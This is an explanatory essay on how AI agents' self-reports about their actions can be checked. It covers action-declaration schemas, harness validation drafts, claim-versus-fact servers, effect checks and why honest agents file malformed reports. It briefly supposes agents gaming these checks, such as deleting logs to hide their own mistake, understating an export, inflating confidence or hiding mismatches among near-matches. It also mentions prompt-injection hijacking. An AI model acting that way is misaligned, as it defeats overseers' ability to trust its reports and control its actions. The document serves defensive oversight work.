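# Malformed and Incoherent Self-Reports by AI Agents as a Reason to Escalate

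## What counts as a failed self-report?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that works on a task in a loop, proposing an action, looking at the result and then picking the next action. Agents now edit code, move files and send messages with little supervision, and the people who run them often want to know what an agent will do before it acts. They can require the agent to make a statement before each action. Anything an agent states about its own actions, intentions or reasoning is a self-report. Self-reports are sometimes faulty, which may be a sign of misconduct or just a mistake in filling out a form. An overseer who has only the faulty report must decide how to treat it.

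Suppose a company asks an agent to delete log files more than a year old from a storage drive. The agent finds a folder of logs from 2024 and prepares a command to delete it. Before the command can run, the agent must fill in three fields: the action, the target and the reason. The action must be "read", "write", "move" or "delete", and the other two fields take any text. Here are five reports the agent could submit with this command.

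| Report | Action | Target | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | delete | /archive/logs/2024 | Logs from 2024, past the one-year limit in the request |
| Missing | none | none | none |
| Malformed | tidy | none | Logs from 2024, past the one-year limit in the request |
| Vague | delete | old files | Routine maintenance needed for the task |
| Incoherent | read | /archive/logs/2024 | Checking which logs are past the one-year limit |

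A failed report can be missing, malformed, vague or incoherent. A report is missing when the agent submits the command with no declaration. A malformed report breaks the rule on fields and values, or is unreadable, as when the text stops halfway through. In the table, the agent wrote "tidy", which is not one of the four permitted words, and left out the target. A vague report has the right format but contains nothing that a check could test. For example, "old files" would fit almost any deletion on the drive. An incoherent report contradicts itself, the command beside it, or what happens on the drive afterwards. In the table, the agent declared a read but submitted a delete.

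Whether a report is malformed or only vague depends on how strict the rule is. If the company required the target to be the path of an existing folder, "old files" would break the rule, and software could reject the report without judging its meaning. It is harder to write such a strict rule for reasons. Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, built a system for coding agents that rejects any reason shorter than 20 characters, but a vague reason like "Routine maintenance needed for the task" would still pass.

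A conflict between an agent's report and the effects of its command appears only after the command has run, and it can have an innocent cause. In September 2026, TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* relayed a developer's claim that a coding agent had removed 48,218 files from a live project. The claim came from a Reddit post that has since disappeared. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributed the loss to a technical error. A junction is a link that makes one folder appear inside another. The missing post is weak evidence, but the mechanism is fairly ordinary. An agent that declares one folder and then follows a junction into another has given an incoherent report without intending to mislead.

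A report can also pass every check when the action it describes does serious damage. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a hypothetical database agent that must free up space on a backup drive. The agent finds a folder named "active", takes the name to mean backups still in progress, and deletes the only live restore points. The command is correctly formed and within the agent's permissions. If the agent had filled in the three fields from the storage example, it could have named the action, the target and its reason truthfully and in full. The four kinds of failure are faults in reports and overlap only partly with bad actions. How much they overlap is an empirical question.

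### The software around the agent

A language model produces only text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, runs the agent's loop and carries out its actions. As Bobadilla and colleagues write, "The model decides; the harness acts." The agent acts by issuing a tool call, a structured request such as a shell command or a payment instruction. Each tool has a schema that specifies which fields a call must have and what values they may take. An action declaration is a self-report that the agent makes before acting, in fixed fields that a person or a program can check. In the storage example, the company has added three such fields to the delete tool's schema.

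The check belongs naturally in the harness, because every action passes through it. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists what a harness may do before a tool runs: check permissions, apply policy rules, validate the fields of the call, or hold the call for a person's approval. But adding requirements has side effects. According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), small changes in how a tool is described or validated affect what the model can do with it. Some reports will therefore fail as much because of the required format as because of the agent.

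How much a missing declaration tells us also depends on whether the harness enforces the rule. In *Intent Contracts*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave a cooperative model a standing instruction to write a line headed INTENT before each command that changed anything. Their tasks included a storage cleanup much like the one above. Nothing blocked the model if it left the line out, and it appeared in only 14 of the 30 runs in which the model made a change. Even that figure is generous, because it includes any run with the heading anywhere in the output. Under a rule like this one, a missing declaration is very weak evidence of anything beyond forgetfulness. It would be stronger evidence if the harness rejected undeclared calls and the agent kept submitting them.

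### Declarations and chains of reasoning

Most current models also produce a chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. This is a looser kind of self-report. It can run to many pages, has no required fields, and mixes plans with dead ends and corrections. A declaration is short and commits the agent to a particular claim about a particular action, so an overseer can check "delete, /archive/logs/2024" against the command and the drive. With a chain of thought, the overseer must first work out what the agent is claiming.

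*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) defines two useful measures of the quality of a chain of thought. Legibility is whether a human can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a human would need to reach the same output. Each has a separate score from 0 to 4. The paper's examples involve finding the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. A complete derivation in German, in reply to a question in English, gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. The line "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 4 for legibility and 2 for coverage, because it omits the steps leading to 25.

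The two measures carry over to declarations fairly well, if coverage means including everything a check needs. The vague report in the storage example is legible but covers almost nothing. The malformed report is illegible to software, although a person would guess what "tidy" meant, so legibility depends on the reader. Neither measure detects incoherence. In another of the triangle examples, the model derives 5 correctly, then rejects it in favor of an invented "Newton's law of triangles", and still answers 5. Emmons and colleagues give that chain full marks on both measures. They leave contradictions between reasoning and answer to a separate test, along with faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the computation the model actually performed.

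They also discard every case in which the model got the answer wrong, on the grounds that hard tasks can confuse a model and make its reasoning confused too. On the remaining cases, five models from 2025 scored above 95 percent on both measures. Discarding wrong answers suits a study of whether successful reasoning is visible, but it removes the cases that matter most for judging failed reports, because a confused agent is probably the most likely source of a bad report that conceals nothing.

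Since then the legibility score has gained some acceptance. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose that AI developers publish it for each model, alongside separate results on faithfulness, and note that Google DeepMind already reports it in this form. But reasoning can stay readable while becoming less informative. Google DeepMind found its Gemini 4 Argon model harder to monitor than earlier ones even though the chain of thought stayed legible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a "substantial decrease" in how much incriminating information that model's chain of thought contains when the model misbehaves. As overseers learn less from free-form reasoning, there is more reason to ask agents for short, checkable declarations, and more need to know what a bad one means.

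### Refusing, escalating and suspecting

An overseer can refuse to execute an agent's action, escalate it to a person or a more careful check, or suspect the agent of bad intent. Each of these needs different evidence, but discussions of agent oversight often treat a failed check as leading naturally from one to the next.

The harness can refuse a call that breaks a rule without knowing why the agent made it. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools, treats bad inputs similarly. *Input validation errors as tool execution errors* gives the example of a flight-booking tool that receives a departure date in the past. If the surrounding software doesn't pass the error message on, the model has no information about what went wrong and repeats the mistake. The coding tool Cursor typically sent the same request three times. The protocol now has the tool return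 the error to the model, which can then correct the date without human involvement. The harness would handle "tidy" in the storage example the same way, by rejecting the call and naming the fault so that the agent can try again.

Escalation takes up a person's time, so there should be reason to think that person can help. Doubt about the target is a good reason. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) describes a gate that holds back any call whose target is missing or ambiguous and has the agent ask for clarification instead. If the user's request to clear "old files" never made clear which files, the agent's declaration is vague because the instruction was, and only the user can say which files they meant. The stakes matter too, though designers differ on how. The gate in *Hallucination as Exploit* (2026) can allow, ask or block. It asks when the evidence for an action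 is incomplete but the action is reversible, and blocks when the evidence contradicts the action. Under that rule, it would not ask about a permanent deletion. Many companies would instead want a person to look at the irreversible cases first.

*The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) is a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. It specifies different responses for different faults. Missing and malformed declarations are rejected with separate codes, a vague reason for retrying triggers a logged warning, and a mismatch between the declared and actual actions triggers an alert. It also requires human review once an agent has been denied the same action a set number of times.

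Suspicion is a belief about why the report failed, and it needs a different kind of evidence than the failure itself. When Bobadilla and colleagues' system finds that a command declared as read-only has changed a file, it has proved the declaration false, but they note that this does not by itself establish that the agent was cheating. Wang and colleagues observe that an agent "can carry out the wrong task without wanting to cause harm", just by settling on one reading of an ambiguous request. Examining the actions more closely may not settle the question, because OpenAI reports that for some subtle kinds of misbehavior, honest mistakes are hard to tell from strategic ones when a monitor has access only to the model's actions.

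OpenAI's severity scale distinguishes behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to (severity 3) from behavior that the monitor judges to be part of a broader misaligned plan (severity 4). Deleting data from cloud storage without asking the user is an example of severity 3. The monitor has only ever assigned severity 4 by mistake or in artificial tests.

The incoherent report in the storage example shows that refusing a call, escalating it and suspecting the agent have very different thresholds. The mismatch between "read" and a delete command is enough to refuse the call. Deletion is permanent, which is a fair reason to send the call to a person. Suspecting the agent would take more evidence, such as a record of it labeling permitted deletions correctly and mislabeling only the forbidden ones.

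### What would make a failed report evidence

A false positive is an alarm raised by an action that was harmless and authorized. A harness that rejects "tidy" as an invalid value is right about the report, but it produces a false positive if it then warns of misconduct when the agent was only clearing old logs. False positives waste time, and people who see many of them stop paying attention. Emmons and colleagues give a model full marks for coverage if it openly states that it guessed at a multiple-choice question. They knew that a model could work out the answer silently and claim to have guessed, but they judged that penalizing honest guesses would produce too many false positives.

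The base rate is how often misconduct occurs, before anyone looks at a report, and for ordinary work it appears to be low. OpenAI re-ran 54,218 past internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and simulated tools, and its monitor flagged 34 of them at severity 3 or above, about one in 1,600. Some of those flags may be mistaken, and they come from one company's tasks, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often agents misbehave elsewhere. But if misconduct is about this rare, and harmless tasks produce failed reports at even a modest rate, the harmless failures will far outnumber the serious cases.

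The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a sign appears with misconduct than without it. If agents give vague reasons as often for forbidden deletions as for permitted ones, the ratio is one, and a vague reason is no evidence of misconduct. A high ratio makes the sign worth acting on. The ratio can also be below one. An agent with something to hide might write its reports more carefully than an agent with nothing to hide, and then a sloppy report would be slight evidence against misconduct.

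Whether a failed report should raise suspicion therefore depends on how often agents give failed reports while doing harmless, authorized work and how often they do so while misbehaving. Both rates need to be measured separately for each kind of failure, since a missing declaration and an incoherent one may have quite different causes.

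## How can an agent declare an action so that it can be checked?

Overseers can count failed reports only if software checks every report by the same rules. The software can apply three kinds of check. A format check tests whether a declaration has the required fields, filled with permitted values. A binding check compares the declaration with the tool call it accompanies and with what the user asked for. An effect check compares what changed with what someone approved beforehand.

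In the storage example, a format check would reject the report that listed its action as "tidy". A binding check would reject the report that declared a read but accompanied a delete command. Only an effect check would catch a delete command that followed a link into a second folder.

### The Intent Declaration Primitive

The Intent Declaration Primitive, Sato's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, combines a format check with a log. It is an individual draft by one author, not a standard. Version 05, dated 30 June 2026, expires on 30 December and carries the usual notice that others should cite it only as "work in progress". Its eleven required fields would look something like this in the storage example:

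| Field | Content | Storage example |
|---|---|---|
| Four identifiers | The declaration, the session, the object the agent may act on, and the credential that permits it | The object is the storage drive |
| Step number | Position in the session | 4 |
| Requested action | The action's exact name in the access policy | storage:logs:delete |
| Declared goal | Up to 500 characters | Clear logs past the one-year limit |
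| Reasoning basis | One of six types, plus up to 1,000 characters | Instruction: the user asked for this in the current session |
| Confidence | A number from 0 to 1 | 0.9 |
| Need for a person | None, recommended or required | None |
| Timestamp | When the agent wrote the declaration | 09:14 UTC |

None of these fields names the folder. "/archive/logs/2024" would appear only in the free text, which software can't reliably compare with a command. The company could avoid this by registering every folder as a separate object, but that would be a lot of work for a large drive. Sato also allows agents with limited reasoning ability to use a shorter form that leaves out the goal, the reasoning basis and the confidence. The harness must accept the short form unless the company has ruled it out for the type of object involved, so a declaration with no reason is not always a failed report.

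The harness validates a declaration in a fixed order:

1. If there is no declaration, it rejects the request with the code IDP_MISSING.
2. If the fields don't conform to the specification, it rejects the request with IDP_MALFORMED.
3. If an earlier declaration used the same identifier, it rejects the request as a duplicate.
4. If the object or the credential differs from the one the agent presented, it rejects the request as a mismatch.
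5. It confirms that the step number is higher than the last one, then checks any optional references and any explanation for a retry.

A harness that stops at the first fault reports only that fault. If a declaration is malformed and also names the wrong object, the agent gets IDP_MALFORMED, and the more serious problem goes unreported until the agent fixes the format.

A declaration that passes validation goes into a signed log before the harness consults its access policy, and so before anything runs. The agent can't write to the log, so it can't make up a reason after seeing how the action turned out. The draft doesn't require an entry for declarations that fail validation, so a company that wanted to know how often its agents submit malformed declarations would have to record the rejections separately. The harness that Bobadilla and colleagues built for coding agents records every attempt,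 whether or not it was acceptable.

After the action has run, the harness checks whether the requested action in the log is identical, character for character, to the name of the action it carried out. This test catches little, because the agent sends the action and the declaration in the same request and can pass by writing the same name twice. The name also doesn't include a folder, so "storage:logs:delete" matches whichever logs the command removed, and would match even if a link had led the command somewhere else. Because the check runs after the action, it can't prevent a permanent deletion.

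In the previous version, from earlier in June 2026, Sato treated any mismatch as a critical finding that suspended the session until a person dealt with it. Version 05 reduces the finding to a warning. The previous version also listed three possible causes of a mismatch: a programming error, an agent that came under someone else's control after submitting its declaration, or an agent that exploited the delay between declaring and acting. The string comparison gives the same result for all three, and Sato leaves a person to work out which occurred.

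Version 05 adds a partial match for names that belong to the same family but differ in detail, such as "atp:booking:\*" and "atp:booking:confirm". Sato warns that an agent could hide a real mismatch among many near-matches. The draft's remedies are an alert when near-matches become frequent and a rule that the harness must reject wildcards as malformed. Under that rule, the harness would reject the draft's own example of a partial match before comparing the names.

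### Retry limits and confidence warnings

The draft also has the harness count repeated denials across an agent's declarations, using its own log rather than relying on the agent. The operator chooses how many denials of the same action lead to human review, and an example policy in the previous version sets the limit at three. Sato adds a second limit in a companion draft covering the agent's whole loop. By default, the session stalls after five denials in a row and the harness notifies a person.

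An agent that retries a denied action must state what has changed since the denial. Under the companion draft, the statement must mention a field from the denial message or another change that the harness can observe, and the harness refuses generic text such as "retrying". Software can therefore check whether a reason is too vague if it has a list of specific things to look for. The test is shallow, because an agent could pass by copying a field name from the denial message.

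Both limits count denials, but a missing or malformed declaration never reaches the policy, so an agent could apparently keep submitting malformed declarations without hitting either limit. Sato may not intend this, since the previous version lists IDP_MISSING and IDP_MALFORMED among its denial codes. Still, it is a significant gap for anyone who wants repeated failed reports to lead to escalation.

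The confidence warning is meant to catch overconfident agents. Over a window of ten or more declarations, the harness divides the number of requests it denied or sent to a person by the number of declarations with a confidence of at least 0.80. If the result is above 0.40, it logs a warning, and the access policy may then treat the agent more strictly. Sato explains such a result as meaning that more than 40 percent of the agent's high-confidence declarations ended badly.

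The arithmetic doesn't support that explanation. Suppose an agent makes ten declarations, five with a confidence of 0.9 and five with a confidence of 0.3. The harness permits all five of the confident requests and denies three of the doubtful ones. The agent has judged its requests well, but going by the fields in the draft's log entry, the harness divides three by five, gets 0.6 and issues a warning. An agent that often asked for a person's decision, as the draft allows, would also raise its own score. A confidence warning is therefore poor evidence of anything as the draft stands, though an easy fix would be to count only the denials of high-confidence requests.

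Confidence gets this attention because it can affect what an agent may do. One example policy in the previous version lets an agent close a booking on its own only if it declares a confidence of at least 0.8. Sato recognizes that agents could inflate the number, and version 05 forbids using it as the sole basis for extra privileges. The companion draft goes further and tells the harness not to validate a declaration's content "beyond schema conformance". The drafts therefore conflict on whether a policy should read the declaration at all.

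### Comparing claims with facts the server holds

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, avoid this problem by giving no authority to anything the agent writes. The agent attaches a structured explanation to each tool call, and the server treats every field as an unproven claim. The server here is the application's own software, which does the harness's job. It holds its own records, and it compares each claim with them:

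| What the agent claims | What the server compares it with |
|---|---|
| Purpose | A record of what the user requested |
| Tool | The official list of tools, and those open to the agent for this request |
| Operation, target, amount and destination | The command itself, and the limits of the user's request |
| Rules that permit the action | The current policy |
| Risk | The server's own risk rating |
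| Untrusted material in the agent's context | The server's record of that material |
| Fingerprints of the request, policy and command | The current fingerprints |

A fingerprint is a short code computed from a document, and it changes if the document does. It lets the server detect an agent relying on an outdated version of the policy. The explanation can also include a summary in ordinary language, such as "Routine maintenance needed for the task", but the summary doesn't affect the server's decision.

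The outcome is allow, review or deny. The server denies a call if a claim contradicts a fact that matters for the action, such as its target. It sends the call to review if the agent declares high uncertainty, understates the risk or leaves out evidence, or if the server can't look up one of its own facts. It allows the call only if every claim matches and the tool is not high-risk. A call under review becomes a draft that can't run. If a person approves the draft, the server must reload its facts and repeat the check, since the request or the policy may have changed.

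Zhu and Wang's server sends malformed explanations to review, whereas Sato's harness would reject them. It also reads whatever parts it can. In the storage example, the value "tidy" alone would lead to review, but if the same explanation named a different folder from the one in the command, the server would deny the call. A broken field therefore can't hide a contradiction in a readable one, which could happen in Sato's sequence.

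### Why a claim can tighten permission but never widen it

Zhu and Wang rank the three outcomes by strictness: allow < review < deny. Three separate checks each produce an outcome, and the strictest one wins:

final outcome = max(access rules, claim check, effect controls)

The access rules are the application's ordinary permissions, and the effect controls are any further safeguards on what the action does. The final outcome is the strictest result from the access rules, the effect controls and the claim check, so it can never be more lenient than the access rules alone. If the access rules require review and the agent's claims all match, the claim check returns allow, but the call still needs review. If the access rules would allow the call but a claim is false, the call is denied. Zhu and Wang also ran their code on all 27 combinations of three outcomes and got the strictest one each time.

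Individual fields follow the same principle. If an agent declares high uncertainty, its call goes to review, but declaring low uncertainty has no effect. Understating the risk also leads to review, and the server's own risk rating applies regardless. Inflating a number might help an agent under one of Sato's example policies, but it would gain nothing here.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the server's facts. Someone has to turn "delete the logs more than a year old" into a list of permitted operations and limits before the agent starts. Zhu and Wang assume that this list, the policy and the risk ratings are all correct. That seems reasonable for a task with clear limits, such as exporting one collection of records. The list would be much harder to get right for an open-ended request like "clean up the drive", and a mistake in it would make the server deny good calls and allow bad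 ones.

### The bound check

When a claim involves a quantity, the server applies a double inequality:

amount in the command ≤ amount claimed ≤ amount in the user's request

The sample explanation in the paper is for an export of at most 50 records. If the user's request also has a limit of 50, the check works like this:

| Records in the command | Records claimed | Limit in the request | Result |
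|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 45 | 50 | Pass |
| 60 | 50 | 50 | Deny: the command exceeds the claim |
| 60 | 60 | 50 | Deny: the claim is accurate, but the request doesn't cover it |
| 40 | 30 | 50 | Deny: the request covers the command, but the claim doesn't |
| 40 | none | 50 | Review: there is no claim to compare |

Even the call that passes would go to a person if the server rates exports as high-risk, as it does in the sample. A similar rule applies to lists of data fields. The command may use only fields in the claim, and the claim may include only fields in the request.

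The third and fourth rows are denied for different reasons. The agent that claims 60 records gave an accurate report of an action it had no permission to take, while the agent that claims 30 gave a false report of an acceptable action. An overseer who wants to know whether bad reports go with bad actions has to distinguish these cases. Zhu and Wang's reason codes help, since one is specifically for commands that exceed the user's request even when the explanation matches.

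A binding check also needs a claim that can be contradicted. In Bobadilla and colleagues' system, the agent must label each shell command with one of seven types, but it gives only a free-text reason for a file edit. So only a shell command can fail to match its declaration.

### What each part of the check catches

Zhu and Wang tested how much each part of the check contributes by running weaker versions of it. They wrote 68 scenarios, 48 of which contained a contradiction that the server should deny. The weakest version accepted any explanation that wasn't blank. The second only validated the schema. The third, payload binding, also compared the explanation with the tool, operation, target and amounts in the command. The full version added the user's request, the policy, the untrusted material and the fingerprints. Each version decided which calls to forward to a part of the application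 that creates drafts.

| Version of the check | Contradictions forwarded, out of 48 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any explanation | 48 | 1.0000 |
| Schema only | 44 | 0.9167 |
| Payload binding | 28 | 0.5833 |
| Full check | 0 | 0.0000 |

All four versions also forwarded the 20 scenarios without such a contradiction, so the full check did not get its result by blocking everything.

Schema validation stopped only four of the 48 contradictions, because a false statement can still fit the schema. Payload binding stopped another 16. It missed cases in which the explanation matched the command but something else was wrong, such as a command that went beyond the user's request. To catch those, the server needs information from a source other than the agent.

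A forwarded call does not necessarily run. Every forwarded call in this test ended as a draft, and in practice a person would review many of them. In a larger set of 136 scenarios, Zhu and Wang counted how many contradictions each version allowed without review. Schema validation allowed 55 of 96, payload binding allowed 35, and the full check again allowed none.

These figures don't show how the checks would perform against real agents. Zhu and Wang wrote the scenarios and took the correct answers from the same rules that the full check implements, so a perfect score means that the code follows those rules. The 0.9167 share depends on the mix of scenarios and would have been lower if more of them had involved malformed explanations. Zhu and Wang have not released their code, and they disclose that they work for Accentrust, which maintains the OpenPort software that the check is designed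 to fit. The ranking of the checks is more credible than the numbers, because each version tests for things that the weaker ones omit.

Zhu and Wang also tried the check on 12 attacks they had not written, taken from the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark that tests whether instructions hidden in documents can hijack an agent. In these attacks, the hijacked agent accurately describes an action that the user never requested. All four versions kept these actions from running immediately, because the banking tools were high-risk and always went to review. The full check changed the outcome from review to deny, so its benefit here was a clearer diagnosis, which would save a reviewer some work.

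### Whether models can write the claims

A detailed explanation lets the server check more, but it also gives the agent more chances to make a mistake. In July 2026, Zhu and Wang asked four hosted models to write explanations for 12 invented tasks, twice each. The prompt supplied the schema and all the facts the models needed. In 71 of the 96 attempts, the explanation led the server to the outcome the rules specified.

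Most of the failures had little to do with judgment. GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 Next 80B got the specified outcome every time. DeepSeek V4 Flash did so in all 16 attempts that produced a response, and the other eight failed because of the hosting service. Nemotron 3 Nano 30B, the smallest of the four models, did so in seven of 24 attempts. The software could read only seven of its responses, and only two of those followed the schema.

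The models then received an error message, or confirmation that there was no error, and tried again. The total fell to 66 out of 96, because three attempts improved but eight that had been right went wrong. In a separate test, the models tried to repair explanations that Zhu and Wang had deliberately broken, and succeeded in 19 of 32 attempts. Qwen3 Next repaired only two of eight, although it had made no errors when writing explanations from scratch. When Zhu and Wang later ran the saved explanations through a newer version of their checker, the totals were 70 for the first attempts, 65 for the second attempts and 17 for the repairs.

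The server denied all 64 attempted calls that it should have denied, so the models' mistakes led to unnecessary reviews and denials, not unauthorized actions. The tasks were tidy, the prompt was carefully tuned, and the test did not include the strongest current models. Even so, the models' scores ranged from seven to 24 correct out of 24, which suggests that the rate of malformed explanations depends heavily on the model. An overseer would need a separate baseline for each one.

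### Checking the effects

Format and binding checks examine what an agent is about to do, but the results can still differ from what the command appears to do. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, a system that compares the actual changes with an approved list before making them permanent.

Their main example is invoice 4711. The application approves a single change, from "pending" to "paid". The agent issues a correct command. But the database contains a trigger, which is a rule that makes a further change automatically, and this one also adds a notification that nobody approved. EffectMatch runs the command inside a transaction, a mode in which the database can still undo everything. It collects the changes and compares them with the approved list:

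- Approved: {invoice 4711: pending → paid}
- Observed: {invoice 4711: pending → paid; new notification for invoice 4711}

If the lists are identical, the result is "exact" and the changes become permanent. Here the result is "diverged", so EffectMatch undoes both changes and blocks any later work that depends on the payment status. The result is "indeterminate" when the system can't confirm that it has seen every change.

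Zhang and colleagues introduced faults into 12 business tasks, giving 39 combinations of task and fault, and ran each combination three times. EffectMatch rejected every faulty run and accepted every run without a fault. It also stopped every incorrect change they tested on 206 public tasks. The researchers chose the faults, so the results show that the method works where the system can observe every change. EffectMatch refuses to start an operation if it finds a route for changes that it can neither observe nor block.

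That condition is hard to meet outside a database. An ordinary storage drive has no transaction to reverse, so a company would need to keep snapshots or move files to a holding area before deleting them. A payment to an outside bank can't be undone. If the bank's reply gets lost, EffectMatch can only record the result as indeterminate and stop the agent from paying again. Someone also has to specify the approved changes in advance, which the researchers did by hand in the tests on the 12 business tasks.

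The approved list and the report of effects can't come from the agent, because the check would then amount to what Zhang and colleagues call "self-attestation". An action declaration has the same limit. Comparing the effects with the declaration tests whether the agent reported accurately, but testing whether the action was acceptable requires comparing them with an independent approval. An agent that declared "mark the invoice as paid" for invoice 4711 would fail both comparisons because of a trigger it may not have known about.

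### Reasons that no check can confirm

Suppose the user asks the agent in the storage example to delete the 2024 logs, but the agent deletes them because they contain evidence of its earlier mistake. The declaration has the right format, the command matches it, the user's request covers the deletion, and the command deletes only the approved files. The agent passes all three checks without ever stating its real reason.

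Software can verify part of a stated reason. Under Sato's draft, an agent that gives "instruction" as its basis must identify where the instruction came from, and a harness could look it up. That would show that the instruction existed, but not that the agent acted because of it. Zhu and Wang cite research showing that models' explanations can leave out factors that influenced their answers. This is why their server looks for facts about the action instead of judging whether the explanation is sincere.

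A failed check doesn't show why the declaration and the action differ either. The agent that claimed 30 records and exported 40 may have miscounted, or it may have wanted the export to look smaller.

A declaration that matches its command is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same model usually writes both. An agent that misreads "more than a year old" as "more than a month old" will probably declare the wrong folder and then delete it, giving a clear and consistent reason. Payload binding would miss the mistake. The server would catch it only by comparing the command with its own record of the request.

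## Why do agents with nothing to hide give failed reports?

An agent that is doing exactly what the user asked can still give a failed report, because the model may fail to fit the action into a schema someone else designed, the hosting service may run the model incorrectly, or the checker may apply the wrong rule. Most of the available measurements cover tool calls and chains of thought rather than declarations, but the same models and much of the same software produce all three.

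### An unfamiliar interface

A developer can offer a model the same action, with the same result, in many forms. One design for a thermostat gives the model a tool named "set_thermostat" with fields for zone, mode and temperature. Another puts every heating function into one tool named "execute", and the model picks the function in an "operation" field. A third requires five calls: one to open a transaction, one for each of the three settings, and one to commit.

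Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, tested whether models perform equally well with different schemas for the same actions. They built a simulated environment with 168 operations, for tasks such as controlling home heating, managing calendars and navigating by car, and wrote 2,748 requests for it. They then rewrote the schema in 31 ways by merging, splitting or renaming tools, rearranging their fields, or spreading one action over several calls. Software translated every call back into the original actions, and the researchers confirmed that correct calls had the same results under every variant. Because the tasks and actions stayed fixed, any change in a model's success had to come from the schema. If a call broke the schema, the environment rejected it, returned an error and let the model try again.

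Success rates ranged from 0 to 97 percent across eleven models, and a single model's rate could also vary widely with the schema. Gemma-4-12B completed 79 percent of the tasks with the original schema and none when each domain's functions were merged into one tool. The same change lowered Qwen2.5-32B's rate by one point. The two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, each had a 32-point gap between equivalent schemas. Cosmetic changes (reordering the fields, nesting them or removing the descriptions) shifted the rate of each of the nine open models by at most four points.

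Spreading one action over several calls was the hardest change for most of the older models. Qwen3-4B fell from 77 percent to 28 percent with transactions, and to 7 percent when it had to look up each tool's fields before using them. A harness that requires a separate declaration before every action adds a similar step, so some agents will probably get it wrong.

These are rates of task success, and many of the failures were correctly formatted calls that made the wrong choice. To isolate the effect of formatting, Liu and colleagues scored the variants again in an environment that executed the original action, instead of rejecting the call, whenever software could decode a call that broke the schema. With merged tools, this raised the success of Qwen3-30B-A3B by 69 points, from about 7 percent to almost its original score. The model had usually chosen the right action but written it in the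 wrong place, calling "set_thermostat" directly instead of calling "execute" with "set_thermostat" as the operation. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, had 66 percent of its calls rejected under the merged schema, which would look alarming in a log.

Models didn't always do better when the environment executed their faulty calls. On one variant, Qwen2.5-14B did 13 points worse that way than when it got an error message and a second chance. The newest open models gained at most two points on any variant from having faulty calls executed, because they rarely failed on form alone. Even so, one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, produced malformed calls on 24.8 percent of requests when each merged tool had a separate block of fields for every function and the model had to fill in exactly one. With a simpler layout for the merged tools, its success was only six points below its original score.

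Much of this problem is easy to fix. Adding one sentence that explained the format raised Qwen3-4B's score from 36 to 64 percent with merged tools, and from 7 to 52 percent when it had to look up the fields first. Training also worked, but only for schemas of the same kinds as those in the training data, or similar kinds. A company that invents its own declaration format is therefore likely to see more malformed reports than with a familiar one, at least until it explains the format properly.

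It can also measure the problem in advance. Running a model on about 100 real tasks per schema ranked the schemas almost as well as the full test. Isolated commands predicted performance less well. Six of the seven older models followed the look-up procedure on at least two-thirds of simple instructions but completed no more than 29 percent of the full tasks.

Most of the evidence comes from one simulated environment, though the pattern also appeared on public benchmarks. On one benchmark, merging the tools cut Qwen3.5-27B's score from 73 percent to about 6 percent in a test without error messages or retries.

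### A checker with an incomplete list

Sometimes the report is fine and the checker is wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, built a checker for shell commands and tried it on 9,930 commands for 482 programs. Of these, 1,986 were valid examples from a public collection, and the rest contained deliberate errors. The checker runs three tests before a command executes:

1. It has the shell parse the command without running it, which reveals syntax errors.
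2. It looks up whether the program exists on the machine.
3. It compares the command's options, such as "-r" or "--color", with a list of options that software extracted from the program's help text.

The first two tests are exact, because the shell's parser determines whether syntax is valid and the machine either has the program or doesn't. They caught every syntax error and every nonexistent program, which together made up half of all the errors, and never flagged a valid command. The third test caught 91.6 percent of the invalid options, but its accuracy depends on the quality of its list. Together, the three tests caught 95.8 percent of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 198 valid ones, or 10.0 percent.

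All 198 false positives contained a real option that the software had failed to extract from the help text. For example, the search program grep accepts "--colour" as well as "--color", and a checker that lists only the American spelling would flag the British one. The false positives were spread over 95 programs, with at most eight for any one program, so correcting a single entry would not have fixed them all. An overseer who treated them as mistakes by an agent would have been wrong in every case.

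Althoubi reduces the problem by letting the checker abstain. The checker skips the third test if a program's help text yields no options, which happened for about 9 percent of programs. A stricter version also abstains on options with one dash and several letters, because "-xvf" might be one option or three. The stricter version lowered the false positive rate to 7.0 percent without missing any more errors, but it could not have missed more in this test because none of the deliberate errors was of this type. An agent that invented such an option would get past the checker.

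The checks then feed a gate, which blocks any command that fails an exact test. If a command has a suspicious option, the gate issues a warning but lets it run. Althoubi argues that this makes a wrongful block impossible, but the paper's limitations include some exceptions. The parser rejects incomplete fragments of commands, and the lookup misses user-defined shortcuts. The tests also used artificial errors on one Linux machine. The only real model output was 42 commands and nine edits, all valid, so the results don't show how often agents make these mistakes.

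The distinction still applies to declarations. In the storage example, the test that rejects "tidy" is exact. But if the harness rejected a target because the folder was missing from a list someone compiled last month, the list could easily be wrong.

### Files that change before the action lands

A report can also become false after the agent has written it. If an agent decides to replace lines 40 to 52 of a file and someone then adds a line near the top, the same instruction overwrites the wrong lines without producing an error. Althoubi tested this with 640 edits to 224 Python files. A shift of one line made edits by line number silently corrupt the file 99.1 percent of the time. Edits that named a function changed a different function of the same name 12.7 percent of the time, even with no shift.

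Edits that quoted the existing code were much safer. If the quoted code no longer matched the file, the edit failed with an error, and the agent could read the file again. These edits never landed in the wrong place as long as the software required an exact match and rejected ambiguous matches.

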